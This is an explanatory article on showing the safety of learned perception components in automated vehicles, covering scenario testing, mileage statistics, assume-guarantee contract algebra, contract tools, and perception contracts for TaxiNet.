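# Contracts and driving scenarios in the safety analysis of learned components in vehicles and other cyber-physical systems

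## Learned components in vehicles and why their safety is hard to show

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car, aircraft or drone, software senses and controls physical processes. Engineers used to write nearly all of this software by hand to meet a list of requirements, and they still write much of it that way. Most software that interprets camera images is instead trained. Developers collect a large set of example images with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs agree with those answers. A part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data is called a learned component.

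Learned components are central to the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions. They make safety harder to show because the established methods for critical software start from a statement of what each part must do, and nobody has such a statement for a perception network.

### The closed loop and a braking example

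Automated driving is a closed loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, perception software uses the measurements to estimate what is there, control software picks an action, and the brakes, throttle and steering carry it out. The car then moves and other road users react, which changes what the sensors measure next. Learned components are usually used for perception, but developers now use them in later stages too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes vehicles and drones that use very large, broadly trained networks for reasoning and planning, and warns that information about uncertainty can be lost each time one stage between sensor and action passes its output to the next.

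Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, work with a deliberately simple case, a car with automatic emergency braking. Three sensors estimate the distance to the car ahead:

- A radar, whose manufacturer guarantees that the error stays within a certain bound if the car ahead has at least a certain width.
- A laser sensor, with a similar guarantee if the air is free of rain, snow and other particles.
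- A camera with a neural network behind it, which the car's makers expect to work well in practice and for which nobody guarantees anything.

The perception system outputs the median of the three distance estimates, so that a single outlier cannot determine the result. A controller compares this distance with a danger threshold that depends on the car's speed, and commands full braking when the distance falls below the threshold. The brakes then slow the car by a known amount. The regulator in the example wants an argument that, with confidence z, the car stays at least x metres from the car ahead in at least y per cent of cases.

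Some working driverless cars also combine several kinds of sensor, including those of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is to combine sensors because cameras alone are not enough. The industry has argued for years over whether cameras are enough.

### A task without a specification

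In the braking example, the controller's specification is to brake fully below the danger threshold. An engineer can check the code against this and perhaps prove that the two match. A natural specification for the camera network would be something like "output the true distance, to within two metres". But the network's input is a grid of pixel values, and the true distance is a fact about the road. To check the network against that specification for every possible input, someone would have to define which pixel grids show a vehicle at, say, 20 metres, in sun and at dusk, including vans, trailers and cars with loads on their roofs. Nobody knows how to write such a definition, and if someone did, it could replace the network.

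Zheng and colleagues approach the same gap from the requirements. A rule such as collision avoidance concerns objects, their positions and how these change over time, not pixels. Researchers can write narrower specifications for a network and sometimes prove them. They might prove, for example, that a slight change in brightness never shifts the output by more than a small amount, but a network that is consistently wrong by thirty metres could also satisfy this specification. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that a proved property of a model has practical value only once someone has connected it to the requirements of the surrounding system.

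Instead of a specification, developers have test data, which consists of images with known distances that they kept out of the training set. A high score on these images is useful but does not show that the car is safe, because accuracy is an average that counts every image equally. Suppose a network makes large errors on 1 per cent of images. If the errors are scattered, the estimate from the next image corrects each one and the car hardly reacts. If they occur in a row as the car approaches an oddly shaped trailer, the car may hit it. The accuracy is the same in both cases. At 20 images a second, ten bad images in a row last half a second, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) covers 10 metres. The direction of the error also matters, since overestimating the distance delays braking, while underestimating it causes unnecessary braking.

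The closed loop makes this worse. A wrong estimate can make the car brake late and come closer to the vehicle ahead than a careful driver would, so the next image is of a kind that is rare in recordings of careful drivers. The network's errors can therefore put the car in the conditions for which its developers have the least data. A weakness in the network may also go unnoticed for a long time because the other sensors compensate for it. In rain, behind a motorcycle, neither the radar's guarantee nor the laser's applies, and the camera's estimate may determine what the car does.

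### Proof in every environment

The network has no specification, but engineers might be able to prove a requirement for the whole car instead. In *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of effort in this area. Let U be the set of all traffic situations in which the car is supposed to work, and let ψ be the safety requirement.

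- *Testing* checks whether the car satisfies ψ in a finite selection of situations from U.
- *Falsification* searches U for one situation in which the car violates ψ.
- *Verification* proves that the car satisfies ψ in every situation in U.

Even if a car passes every test and a search finds no counterexamples, it may be unsafe elsewhere in U. Only verification can guarantee safety across all of U, and according to the survey, verification methods do not scale to complex systems. Five years later, Vin and colleagues still called full verification of systems with learned components intractable.

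The operational design domain (ODD) bounds the set U. It consists of the road, weather, traffic and speed conditions for which the developers designed the system. An ODD can be very small, and Riedmaier and colleagues give the example of a few hundred metres of one particular road, in good visibility only. Operators can also narrow the conditions later, either by choice or because a regulator requires it. According to dpa-AFX's *Waymo stoppt autonome Fahrten auf US-Autobahnen* (2026), California's traffic authority barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, after three of them had driven into a closed construction zone and another had tried to get past two police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other states.

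Even a modest operational design domain (ODD) contains infinitely many traffic situations, so Riedmaier and colleagues regard absolute proof of safety as impossible. Vin and colleagues name more specific obstacles: neural networks have little internal structure that proof methods can use, real roads are hard to describe formally, and a small change to the system, such as another round of training, can invalidate the whole analysis.

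Even unlimited computing power could not prove that a car will never collide, because in some environments the claim is false. If another driver pulls in two metres ahead and brakes hard, no braking system can prevent the collision. Any true theorem that the car avoids collisions therefore has to exclude some behaviour of other people, and someone then has to justify that exclusion for real roads.

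### How many miles would be enough

A developer might instead try to show that the car is safe by driving it and counting the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the car would have to be driven.

Let F be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile, and treat the miles as independent of one another. A car with failure rate F then completes n miles without a failure with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, the tester needs a clean record so long that a car with rate F would achieve it only one time in twenty:

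(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F).

When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. Since −ln 0.05 equals ln 20, the formula shortens to

n ≈ ln 20 / F ≈ 3 / F.

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. The fatality rate F is therefore 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and the required distance n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

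This is the most favourable case, because nobody dies during the test and the test only has to show that the car is no worse than the human average. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula that allows for failures, the distance rises to roughly 435 million miles with one death and roughly 580 million with two. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, a tester would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are more common, so testing for them takes far less driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the zero-failure formula gives about 4 million miles.

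The report estimated that fleets would need decades or centuries, at a time when Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its formula still holds, but its time estimate is dated. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter, and *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported at the end of October that the total had passed 300 million. Tesla claimed 10 million robotaxi miles in December, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that it was unclear whether these include trips under human supervision. At Waymo's current pace, driving 275 million miles takes about sixteen months, but driving 8.8 billion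 would still take 44 years.

This record is substantial evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. El Español gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes, a reduction of 82 per cent. The analysis is the company's own, and one can dispute its choice of human benchmark, but the counts are too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. The same miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the average human rate, 300 million miles would involve about 3.3 deaths, so even a record with no deaths would only just show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower, and a single death would be enough to prevent that conclusion. The human average also covers every kind of road and vehicle, so it is probably the wrong comparison for a service that runs mainly in cities.

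The calculation also treats all n miles as trials of the same car, a weakness that more driving does not fix. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a system safety mailing list, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini on this point. The inference assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Strictly speaking, a developer who retrains the perception network has a new car with no miles. The old miles are presumably still some evidence if the change has only small effects, but the developer needs a reason other than the old mileage to believe that it does. The same problem arises when the car is used differently. Miles on city streets are weak evidence about closed lanes on a freeway, and Waymo had carried customers on freeways for only about a year before the ban.

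RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility that nobody can measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many of them are on the road. By then, the public would already have been exposed to the risk.

### Dividing the problem by component and by situation

Waymo describes its crash statistics as retrospective validation and uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Vin and colleagues, who use the broader term "assurance case", note that such arguments are common in certifying aircraft, defence systems and infrastructure. Engineers start with a claim about the whole system, such as that the car does not hit the vehicle ahead anywhere in its ODD, and split it into smaller claims until a proof, a series of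 tests or a manufacturer's data sheet can support each one. They have two main ways to split a claim.

Engineers can split the car into components and give each one a contract, which pairs an assumption about the component's environment with a guarantee that holds when the assumption does. The laser sensor's specification already has this form, since it bounds the error when the air is clear. If the perception system guarantees the accuracy the controller relies on, the controller guarantees full braking in time, and the brakes guarantee a certain deceleration, these contracts may be enough to prove that the car does not hit the one ahead. Engineers can then check each contract with a suitable method, using a proof for the controller, track measurements for the brakes and simulation for the camera. After retraining the network, they recheck only the contracts that the change affects. The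 camera is still the hard part, because someone has to find a guarantee that the network actually meets and the conditions under which it does so.

Engineers can also test the whole car and divide the traffic into scenarios. A scenario describes how a traffic situation develops over time, such as a car that cuts in from the left and then brakes. In the experience of Riedmaier and colleagues, a scenario typically lasts around ten seconds. Testers run the complete car through many scenarios, mostly in simulation. This takes less effort than simply accumulating mileage, because they can leave out long, uneventful stretches of motorway and harmless events, such as a faster car that cuts in far ahead. They don't need a specification for the network, because the requirement applies to what the car does. But they have to choose which of infinitely many scenarios to run, and then infer the car's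 accident risk in traffic as a whole from results on single scenarios. That inference is among the key challenges of the approach listed in the survey by Riedmaier and colleagues.

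## Assume-guarantee contracts

Assume-guarantee contracts between components come from program verification. In Floyd-Hoare logic, a programmer states what must be true before a command runs and what will be true afterwards. Bertrand Meyer popularised "design by contract", a software engineering technique based on this idea. For programs that run at the same time and share variables, researchers added "rely" conditions, which limit how the other programs may interfere.

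Pre- and postconditions suit a program that finishes, but a brake controller keeps running, and what matters is how its inputs and outputs change over time. Research on contracts for such systems grew rapidly in the 2000s (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, *Contracts for System Design*, 2018). Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed a general model of contracts for the European project SPEEDS. The underlying algebra is older, and *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020) credits it to C. Negulescu, who used it for concurrent programs.

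This work interested carmakers because they buy sensors, brakes and software from suppliers who develop them separately, and many problems appear only when the parts are connected. In a 2008 survey cited by Benveniste and colleagues, 63 per cent of automotive tasks in integration, testing and verification ran late. With contracts, a carmaker can check before any parts exist whether they would work together if each supplier kept its promises.

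### Behaviours, implementations and environments

The mathematics starts from a set B of behaviours, each a complete record of how the relevant quantities change over time. In the braking example, the quantities are the true distance to the car ahead, the measured distance, the brake command and the speed. A property is a set of behaviours, so "no collision" is the set of all behaviours in which the true distance never falls below zero. A component is the set of behaviours it permits. Connecting components M and E leaves only the behaviours that both permit, so the combination is the intersection M ∩ E.

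A contract C = (A, G) consists of two properties, the assumption A and the guarantee G. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, define how components relate to it:

- A component E is an *environment* of C if E ⊆ A, which means that everything E permits satisfies the assumption.
- A component M is an *implementation* of C if M ∩ E ⊆ G for every environment E of C.

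An implementation only needs to be checked against the largest environment, A itself. The condition then becomes M ∩ A ⊆ G, or equivalently M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of all behaviours outside A. The contract therefore does not limit what the component does once the assumption fails.

Two contracts with the same assumption A have the same implementations if their guarantees differ only outside A. Incer and colleagues replace the guarantee G with G ∪ ¬A to give such contracts one standard form, which the formulas below use.

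Benveniste and colleagues call a contract *consistent* if it has a non-empty implementation and *compatible* if it has a non-empty environment. The empty set is excluded because it satisfies any guarantee or assumption. A sensor contract that assumes nothing and guarantees an error both below 1 metre and above 2 metres is inconsistent, because no sensor can meet that guarantee. A contract that assumes snow-free air during a snowfall is incompatible, since the assumption rules out every environment in which the sensor could be used.

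### Comparing and combining contracts

A contract C = (A, G) refines C′ = (A′, G′), written C ≤ C′, when

A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′.

C assumes no more than C′ and guarantees no less, so anyone who relied on C′ can rely on C. For example, a laser sensor that is accurate to 1 metre in clear air and light rain can replace one that is accurate to 2 metres in clear air only.

Two operators combine contracts for the same component:

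- Conjunction: C ∧ C′ = (A ∪ A′, G ∩ G′)
- Merging: C • C′ = (A ∩ A′, (G ∩ G′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ A′))

Suppose one contract guarantees that a camera is accurate to 2 metres by day, and another that it is accurate to 5 metres by night. Their conjunction covers both day and night, and requires 2-metre accuracy by day and 5-metre accuracy by night. Merging them would be useless because the merged contract would assume that it is day and night at once. Merging is for aspects that must hold together. If one team guarantees the camera's accuracy provided the lens is clean, and another guarantees its response time provided the processor stays cool, the merged contract guarantees both accuracy and response time provided the lens is clean and the processor stays cool.

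Composition combines contracts for different components that work together. Let M₁ and M₂ be any implementations of C₁ and C₂. The composed contract is the strictest one for which M₁ and M₂ together are an implementation, and for which each of them, combined with any permitted outside environment, is an acceptable environment for the other. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport first stated this principle, and it leads to the formula

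C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂).

The combined guarantee is that both components meet their own guarantees. The combined assumption is weaker than A₁ ∩ A₂ because the components help satisfy each other's assumptions. The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) contains the behaviours that the two guarantees already rule out, so the outside world does not have to prevent them.

*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a software tool of the same name, gives a small example of composing two contracts. The first component assumes an input i ≤ 2 and guarantees an output o ≤ i. The second takes o as its input, assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees an output p ≤ o. An input of 1.5 satisfies the first component's assumption but may lead to a value of o that violates the second's. The composed contract therefore assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees p ≤ i. It replaces the second component's assumption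 with a condition on the system's input and no longer mentions the internal variable o.

The *quotient* answers the reverse question. Given a contract C for the system and a contract C′ for the parts that already exist, what must the missing part do? The formula is

C / C′ = (A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′)).

The missing part may assume that the system's assumption and the existing parts' guarantees hold. It must then ensure that the system's guarantee and the existing parts' assumptions hold.

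### A braking calculation

Consider a car that approaches a stationary car at a steady 20 m/s (72 km/h). Half a second passes between the braking decision and the moment the brakes take effect, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². It needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

to stop. The controller does not know the true distance, only a measurement that may be wrong by up to 2 metres. In the bad case the measurement is 2 metres too long, so the controller has to brake as soon as it reads 45.3 metres. If the measurement is 2 metres too short, the car brakes at a true distance of 47.3 metres and stops 4 metres early.

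Vin and colleagues divide their emergency braking system into perception, control and actuation, and the same division works here:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee | Who makes the assumption true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The view of the car ahead is clear | The measured distance is within 2 m of the true distance | The environment |
| Controller | The measured distance is within 2 m of the true distance | It commands full braking before the true distance falls below 43.3 m | Perception |
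| Brakes | The road surface allows a deceleration of 6 m/s² | The car slows at 6 m/s² or more from 0.5 s after the command until it stops | The environment |

The requirement for the whole system is also a contract. It assumes a clear view, a road that allows braking at 6 m/s², and a stationary car ahead that first comes into view at least 43.3 metres away. It guarantees that the vehicle never hits that car.

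To show that the composition refines this requirement, an engineer has to check the assumptions and the guarantee. The system contract already assumes the clear view and the road surface, and perception supplies the accuracy that the controller assumes. For the guarantee, take the moment of the braking command, when the true distance is at least 43.3 metres. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes take effect and at most 33.3 metres while it slows, so it stops before it reaches the other car. (In the worst case it stops with no room to spare, so a real design would add a margin.)

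Now let the road be slippery, so that it allows only 4 m/s². The car needs 10 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 60 metres, but the controller still brakes at 43.3. When the brakes take effect, 33.3 metres remain, and the car hits the stationary one at

√(20² − 2 × 4 × 33.3) ≈ 11.5 m/s,

or about 42 km/h. Even if the measurement had been 2 metres too short, the impact speed would have been about 10 m/s.

No component has broken its contract. The measurement was within 2 metres, the controller braked in time, and the brakes' contract guarantees 6 m/s² only on a road that allows it. The system contract also holds, because it includes the same assumption. If the engineers had assumed 4 m/s², the controller would have braked at a measured distance of 62 metres. They could also have kept the old threshold and limited the speed on slippery roads to about 16.7 m/s (60 km/h), at which 43.3 metres is just enough.

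### The three premises

The general argument for contracts has the same form as the braking calculation. It rests on three premises:

1. Each part meets its contract.
2. Another part or the environment makes each assumption true.
3. The composition of the contracts refines the requirement for the whole system.

If all three are true, the car meets its requirement in every environment that the system contract permits. This follows from the definitions, so a critic has to dispute a premise or question whether the permitted environments include real roads.

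#### Does each part meet its contract?

This premise is hardest to support for the camera network, whose guarantee has to come from data and usually holds only with some probability.

The definition of an implementation also lets a component satisfy a guarantee by not accepting some inputs. A component is a set of behaviours, and the fewer it permits, the more easily it satisfies a guarantee. A software model that has no reaction to a distance of 30 metres permits no behaviour with that distance, so it cannot violate a guarantee there. But a real controller has to accept whatever measurement it receives. The tool that Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta presented in *OCRA* in 2013 therefore separately checks for what they call receptiveness, which means that the component can respond to every input the environment may send.

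Vacuous contracts are a bigger problem in practice. When the assumption is false, the guarantee counts as kept "ipso facto", as *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) puts it. For example, if a contract assumes a road surface that allows deceleration of 60 m/s², which no real road does, any set of brakes fulfils it, and so does having no brakes. A supplier whose part cannot meet a guarantee can always narrow the assumption until it does, without improving the part.

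The tool OCRA checks every assumption and guarantee for contradictions, so it would reject an assumption that no behaviour satisfies. But a contract whose assumption holds only on one dry test track is still formally compatible, because at least one environment satisfies it. The contract's usefulness depends on how often its assumption holds where people drive, which the basic algebra cannot express.

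Cimatti and colleagues distinguish two ways to read an assumption. On the weak reading, which they find in most earlier work on assume-guarantee reasoning, the assumption only states when the guarantee applies. They use a strict reading, on which the environment must satisfy the assumption, and a component cannot be used in a design where its environment does not. The strict reading is the right one for safety because it obliges the designer to explain why the road will have enough grip for braking at 6 m/s².

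#### Does something make each assumption true?

OCRA turns this premise into formulas. For each part, the system's assumption and the contracts of the other parts must together imply the part's own assumption. The designer then has to list the assumptions, and people tend to leave out the ones that seem obvious.

Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, found an omission of this kind in their own braking example. A supervisor chooses a target speed from the distance to an obstacle, and the vehicle follows that target to within 0.5 m/s. When the obstacle is more than 15 metres away, the road counts as clear, and the supervisor may choose any target in m/s between a tenth and a fifth of the distance in metres, so between 1.6 and 3.2 m/s at 16 metres. But the vehicle accepts a command to keep moving only if the target is at least 2 m/s. Between 15 and 20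 metres, the supervisor may therefore choose a target that the vehicle doesn't accept, and neither contract states this conflict. When the software composed the two contracts, it added an assumption about the environment that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away whenever the road counts as clear.

Narter and colleagues included this condition among the assumptions of their system requirement, and the software then confirmed that the supervisor and vehicle meet the requirement. The result is formally correct, but the condition means that no obstacle may ever be between 15 and 20 metres away, and a car driving towards a stationary obstacle cannot avoid that. In each one-second step of the example, a car that starts at least 20 metres from the obstacle covers at most a fifth of the distance plus half a metre, so it is still at least 15.5 metres away when the step ends. The car must also keep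 moving while the road is clear, so it eventually ends a step between 15 and 20 metres from the obstacle.

The mathematics in the example is correct, since most of the numbers are illustrative and the contracts treat the distance as an outside input that need not follow from the car's speed. But the example shows how a designer can formally satisfy this premise by moving an awkward assumption up to the system level. Someone then has to compare the system's assumptions with real roads and drivers, which takes evidence from outside the algebra.

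#### Circular reasoning in a closed loop

In the braking table, the controller relies on perception, while perception relies only on a clear view. Real perception systems usually rely on more than that. Suppose the camera's estimate is accurate only while the car closes in at less than 25 m/s, and the controller keeps the closing speed below 25 m/s only while the estimate is accurate. Each part's assumption is the other's guarantee, so the two contracts alone don't prove that either guarantee holds.

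That conclusion does not follow. Write x for "the estimate is accurate" and y for "the speed is in range". Perception guarantees that y implies x, and control guarantees that x implies y. Both implications hold when x and y are both false, so a car that is driving too fast with a badly wrong distance estimate violates neither contract. The composition formula correctly handles this case by returning the assumption that at least one of x and y is true. But x and y are internal to the system, so its environment cannot ensure that the assumption holds.

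Engineers can avoid circular reasoning by making each guarantee depend only on earlier time steps. Suppose the estimate is accurate at each step if the speed has been in range up to the step before, and the speed stays in range at each step if the estimate has been accurate up to the step before. If the estimate is accurate and the speed is in range at the start, then by induction both conditions hold at every later step. Engineers have to state the contracts step by step and show separately that the car meets both conditions at the start. They also have to check that the components actually have these delays, because even one pair of guarantees that depend on each other at the same instant makes the argument circular again.

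The induction works for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, because any violation has a first moment. It fails for guarantees that something good will eventually happen. For example, if two cars at a junction each guarantee to set off once the other has gone, both can wait forever without breaking their guarantees. *A Contract Framework for Reasoning about Safety and Progress* (Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton, 2010) gives a condition under which circular reasoning is valid for checking refinement between contracts. The Pacti tool avoids the problem by returning an error when two components feed each other and the assumptions of both depend on what they receive. The engineer then has to break the loop by hand.

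#### Does the composition refine the requirement?

This premise can be checked with logic and physics, and in the braking example a few lines of arithmetic were enough. The weak point is the model behind the arithmetic, which treats deceleration as constant and the other car as a point on a line, so it does not cover a car that stands half in the lane. The requirement may also be too narrow. "Never hit the stationary car ahead" does not cover a pedestrian, or a driver behind who cannot stop as quickly, so even a perfect refinement proof would not reduce either risk.

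### What software can compute

OCRA only checks a decomposition that a designer has already written. Pacti (journal version 2025) can also compute the contract of a composed system or of a missing part, called the quotient. The exact formulas for these contracts are of limited use to an engineer because each operation makes the expressions longer and leaves internal quantities in the result. Pacti therefore requires every contract to list its inputs and outputs, and it eliminates all other quantities. This usually loses some precision but errs on the safe side, since a composed contract may be slightly weaker than the exact one and a quotient slightly stricter.

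In one example, Incer and colleagues use the quotient to derive a requirement for a perception system. A car must behave correctly towards a pedestrian at a crosswalk with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the pedestrian and lies between 1 and 10. The controller's contract guarantees correct behaviour with a probability of at least 1.58r − 0.622 if the network recognises pedestrians at a rate r of 0.6 or more. From these two contracts, Pacti computes that r must be at least 1.02 − 0.063d and never below 0.6. The network must therefore recognise about 96 per cent of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and about 70 per cent at a distance of 5. The system requirement is undemanding, since the required probability falls to zero at a distance of 10. Still, the perception team can test the network against a recognition rate derived from what the car has to do.

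Pacti's first version handled only linear inequalities, and *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) still reports this limit. Linear programming can check whether one such contract refines another. The braking example fits this format only because its speed is fixed. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so with a variable speed an engineer would have to replace the curve with straight lines that lie on or above it. A single line from 0 to 20 m/s gives a braking distance of 16.7 metres at 10 m/s, twice the true value of 8.3. Using more lines reduces the error but adds constraints.

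Linear inequalities also have no built-in way to express "always" or "again and again". Narter and colleagues added this in October 2026 for specifications in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic that lets an engineer state what holds at the start, what holds at every step and what keeps recurring. To their knowledge, nobody had been able to use temporal contracts to compute the contract of a composed system or a missing part in terms of its own inputs and outputs. The composition and quotient in their braking example took 0.93 seconds to compute.

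The running time rises steeply with the number of internal quantities the software must eliminate. In one family of test problems with true-or-false quantities, it was 0.06 seconds for two quantities, 27 seconds for six and more than ten minutes for eight. With real numbers and linear constraints, eight took less than a second. The results are also often weaker than they could be. Narter and colleagues found no unsound result in 16,000 comparisons with exact answers on random problems. But on the non-trivial problems, the procedure that strengthens conditions matched the exact answer in only 35.3 per cent of cases, and the one that weakens them in 78.6 per cent. An exact method based on automata took 62 seconds with five recurring conditions and more than 300 with six, and its result cannot always be translated back into GR(1).

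OCRA's full language describes systems in which some quantities, such as speed, change continuously and others, such as brake commands, jump. Whether one statement in this language implies another is undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. For such contracts, OCRA searches for counterexamples up to a limited length, so refinement may still fail even if it finds none.

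The GR(1) checker of Narter and colleagues has the opposite weakness. It can fail to confirm a refinement that holds, although any refinement it does confirm is correct. When it fails to confirm one, an engineer has to work out by hand whether the design is wrong or the checker was too weak to prove it right.

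## Contracts for learned perception

The braking calculation assumed that the perception system measures distance to within 2 metres. If the system uses a camera and a neural network, engineers first have to find such a guarantee. They can work backwards from the safety requirement and compute which perception outputs the rest of the car could tolerate. They can also work forwards from the errors that a particular network makes on test images, and look for a rule that covers these errors and is still strict enough to keep the car safe. Researchers worked out both methods in detail in 2023, and later work builds on them.

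### Working backwards from the safety requirement

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) divide an autonomous system into a camera, a perception network, a controller and the vehicle's dynamics, meaning how it moves in response to commands. They then leave out the camera and the network, so that the controller and the dynamics form a subsystem, M₁, that engineers can model. The task is to find every sequence of network outputs that keeps M₁ safe.

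The model of M₁ is a finite set of states connected by labelled transitions. The labels record the vehicle's true position after each move and the estimate that the controller receives, which can be anything, however wrong. An algorithm then computes the condition on the estimates:

1. It marks every state in which the vehicle violates the safety property as an error.
2. It works backwards and also marks every state from which the vehicle may reach an error before the network's next output.
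3. It merges states that an observer of the labels cannot tell apart, and treats a merged state as an error if any of its members is one.
4. It deletes the errors and all transitions that lead to them.

The result is the *weakest assumption*, A. A perception system M₂ satisfies A exactly when M₁ and M₂ together satisfy the safety property, so A rules out all unsafe networks and only those. The quotient in the contract algebra also specifies what a missing part must satisfy, but A is a condition on whole sequences of outputs.

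### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. An industrial partner supplied two safety properties: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

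The coarsest model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right strips, with boundaries 2.7 metres to either side of the line. It divides headings into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. That gives nine estimates, but the controller has only three commands: go straight, turn left and turn right. Each command follows from three estimates, and mistaking one of those three for another does no harm because the command is the same.

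The model never reaches an error when the estimates are perfect, but it does when they are arbitrary. With arbitrary estimates, the algorithm finds an assumption with seven states, one for each true situation the aircraft can safely reach. Four of the states are listed here, and the other three are mirror images.

| True situation | What the network may report |
|---|---|
| Centre strip, heading straight | Anything |
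| Right strip, heading right | Only estimates that lead to a left turn |
| Right strip, heading straight | Anything that does not lead to a right turn |
| Centre strip, heading left | Anything that does not lead to a left turn |

This is much weaker than requiring the network to output the true position. When the aircraft is centred, the network may report anything, because the aircraft can recover from any single wrong turn. When the aircraft is in the right strip and heading right, the network may report "centre strip, heading right", which can be wrong by several metres. It may also report "centre, straight" indefinitely while the aircraft rolls along the right strip, since the safety properties only require the aircraft to stay on the taxiway.

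Each row is also a specification that engineers can test on single images, by checking whether the network's estimate for an image with a known true position is among the permitted ones. The method also works with finer divisions. With 101 strips, the network has 303 possible outputs and M₁ has 92,709 states, but the assumption has only 301 states, and a laptop computed it in 82 seconds.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, because a proof would need a mathematical model of the camera and of every light condition. Instead, they ran the network on 11,108 images and counted how often each true position led to each estimate. In their published counts, the network placed a centred aircraft in the centre strip 96.2 per cent of the time. But it placed an aircraft from the left strip in the centre 68.1 per cent of the time, and reported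 a straight heading as a left one 30.4 per cent of the time.

These frequencies show how far the network is from meeting its contract. Păsăreanu and colleagues' model treats errors in position and heading as independent. Multiplying the frequencies on that basis gives a centred and straight aircraft a 29 per cent chance of an unnecessary right turn at the first step. Once the aircraft is in the right strip and heading right, the next estimate has a 26 per cent chance of breaking the assumption. Including the much rarer errors to the left, the network has about an 8 per cent chance of breaking its contract within two steps. For both versions of the network that they analysed, the probability of a violation approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

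They therefore propose to use the assumption as a runtime monitor, which aborts the run at the first violation. In the model, the monitored aircraft never leaves the taxiway, but the model ends when the monitor aborts, whereas a real aircraft still has to stop. The true position is also unknown during operation, so the monitor has to calculate it from past estimates. This works in the model because the aircraft starts at a known place and every command has exactly one outcome. On a real taxiway, wind and tyre slip would soon make the calculation wrong.

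### Working forwards from the network's errors

The forward method starts from a set R of safe states in which the controller would keep the vehicle if perception were perfect. Let x be the true state and e the environment, which includes light, weather and the look of the road. The network's estimate is h(x, e), the controller turns an estimate y into a command g(y), and f gives the next state. A *perception contract* is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. For a set of environments E, it has to satisfy two conditions for every x in R:

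- *Conformance*: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every e in E. The network only reports what the contract permits.
- *Correctness*: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every y in M(x). Whatever permitted estimate the controller acts on, the vehicle stays in R.

As an assume-guarantee contract, M assumes that the environment is in E and the state x is in R, and guarantees that the estimate is in M(x). When the estimate is in M(x), the next state is also in R, so by induction a vehicle that starts in R never leaves it.

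Enlarging M(x) makes the conformance condition easier to satisfy and the correctness condition harder. If the network makes a harmful error in even one state in R under one environment in E, no map satisfies both conditions. The engineers then have to improve the network or the controller, or exclude that state from R or that environment from E.

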